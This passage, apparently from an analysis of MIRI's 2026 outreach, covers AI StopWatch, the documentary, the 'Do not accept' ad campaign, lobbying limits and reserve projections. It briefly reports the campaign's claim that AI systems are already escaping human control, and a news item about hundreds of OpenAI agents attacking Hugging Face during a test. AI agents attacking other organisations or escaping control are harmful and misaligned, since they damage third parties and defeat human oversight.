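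MIRI's most regular new product is AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary about AI seven days a week, with daily digests and a podcast. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) explains that the writers cover jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. They hope that readers who come for these subjects will become more willing to listen to MIRI's views on the long-term danger. In 2024, by contrast, MIRI chose to begin with a book and other material that would stay useful for years. A daily publication helps MIRI respond to events, as it told donors it wanted to do, but it also commits staff to producing something every day.

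MIRI (2026) also used its March newsletter to ask supporters to buy tickets for *The AI Doc*, a documentary that it considered as valuable as its own book for warning the public. Two of its staff had given interviews for the film, but MIRI had no other part in making it. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, which MIRI considered good for a documentary but not enough to reach a critical mass of viewers.

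Soares and Bourgon continued to make MIRI's case in public. Soares joined a panel debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by supporting a treaty to ban superintelligence. In January, Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading research conference. MIRI also said that surveys taken before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard showed that the talk affected people's views. Donors had asked for measurements like this, but MIRI's summary gave no figures, and people who attend such a talk are probably easier to interest than most.

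### The advertising campaign

In autumn 2026, MIRI launched a public campaign called *Do not accept*. Its website presents AI development as a set of terms and conditions that companies have accepted on everyone's behalf. Two of the terms are that AI systems are already escaping human control and that they will very likely kill everyone. Visitors can watch a film and sign a message telling AI companies that they do not accept these terms. The site asks for names and email addresses rather than money.

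According to *rcc's Shortform*, a comment thread on LessWrong (rcc, 2026), MIRI made the campaign with an agency called Don't Panic and planned to show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. MIRI has not published the cost. It spent $250 on advertising in all of 2024, so this was a new kind of expense. The campaign may have been one of the unnamed "large projects" in the 2026 budget MIRI had shown donors. If so, MIRI might have run it without the two large gifts, perhaps on a smaller scale.

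The commenter was pleased that MIRI was paying for public communication but doubted that the film would persuade anyone new. It does not define superintelligence, and viewers might confuse the word with President Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" for AI. It also appeals to viewers' fear of extinction without explaining why superintelligent AI would cause it. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone.

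The reader's point is stronger in 2026 than it would have been a year earlier. The website opens with a news report about hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company, Hugging Face, during a test, so the film's audience may need less explanation. But the commenter is right that people have to visit the website to find the argument. MIRI will learn from the number of signatures how many people the campaign moved to act, but not how many of them already agreed with it.

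The choice of audience also matters for MIRI's tax status. If MIRI spends $8 million on its charitable work in a year, it can spend at most $550,000 on lobbying, of which at most $137,500 can go to grassroots lobbying. A cinema campaign urging people to support a particular bill could easily exceed the grassroots limit. *Do not accept* addresses companies and names no bill, so it probably doesn't count toward either limit.

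On a separate page, MIRI asks readers to press their representatives for an international pause and to pledge to join a march in Washington, which will go ahead only if 100,000 other people pledge. The request to contact representatives is closer to grassroots lobbying, but MIRI does not name a bill there either.

### Whether MIRI needs a fundraiser in December 2026

By early November 2026, MIRI had not announced a winter fundraiser in its latest updates. This is weak evidence that it will not hold one, since the 2019 and 2025 campaigns both opened on December 1 or 2.

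Whether MIRI could skip a campaign and still meet its target of two years' reserves depends partly on how much it expects to spend in 2027. If it began 2026 with the equivalent of $26.3 million and spent $8 million during the year, it would end the year with $18.3 million before any other income. That would last 2.3 years at the same rate, which meets the target. If MIRI expected to spend more than about $9.2 million in 2027, its reserves would fall below two years.

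MIRI could easily reach that level. It would need to spend only 15% more than its median budget for 2026, and it has been recruiting, publishing every day and paying for advertising.
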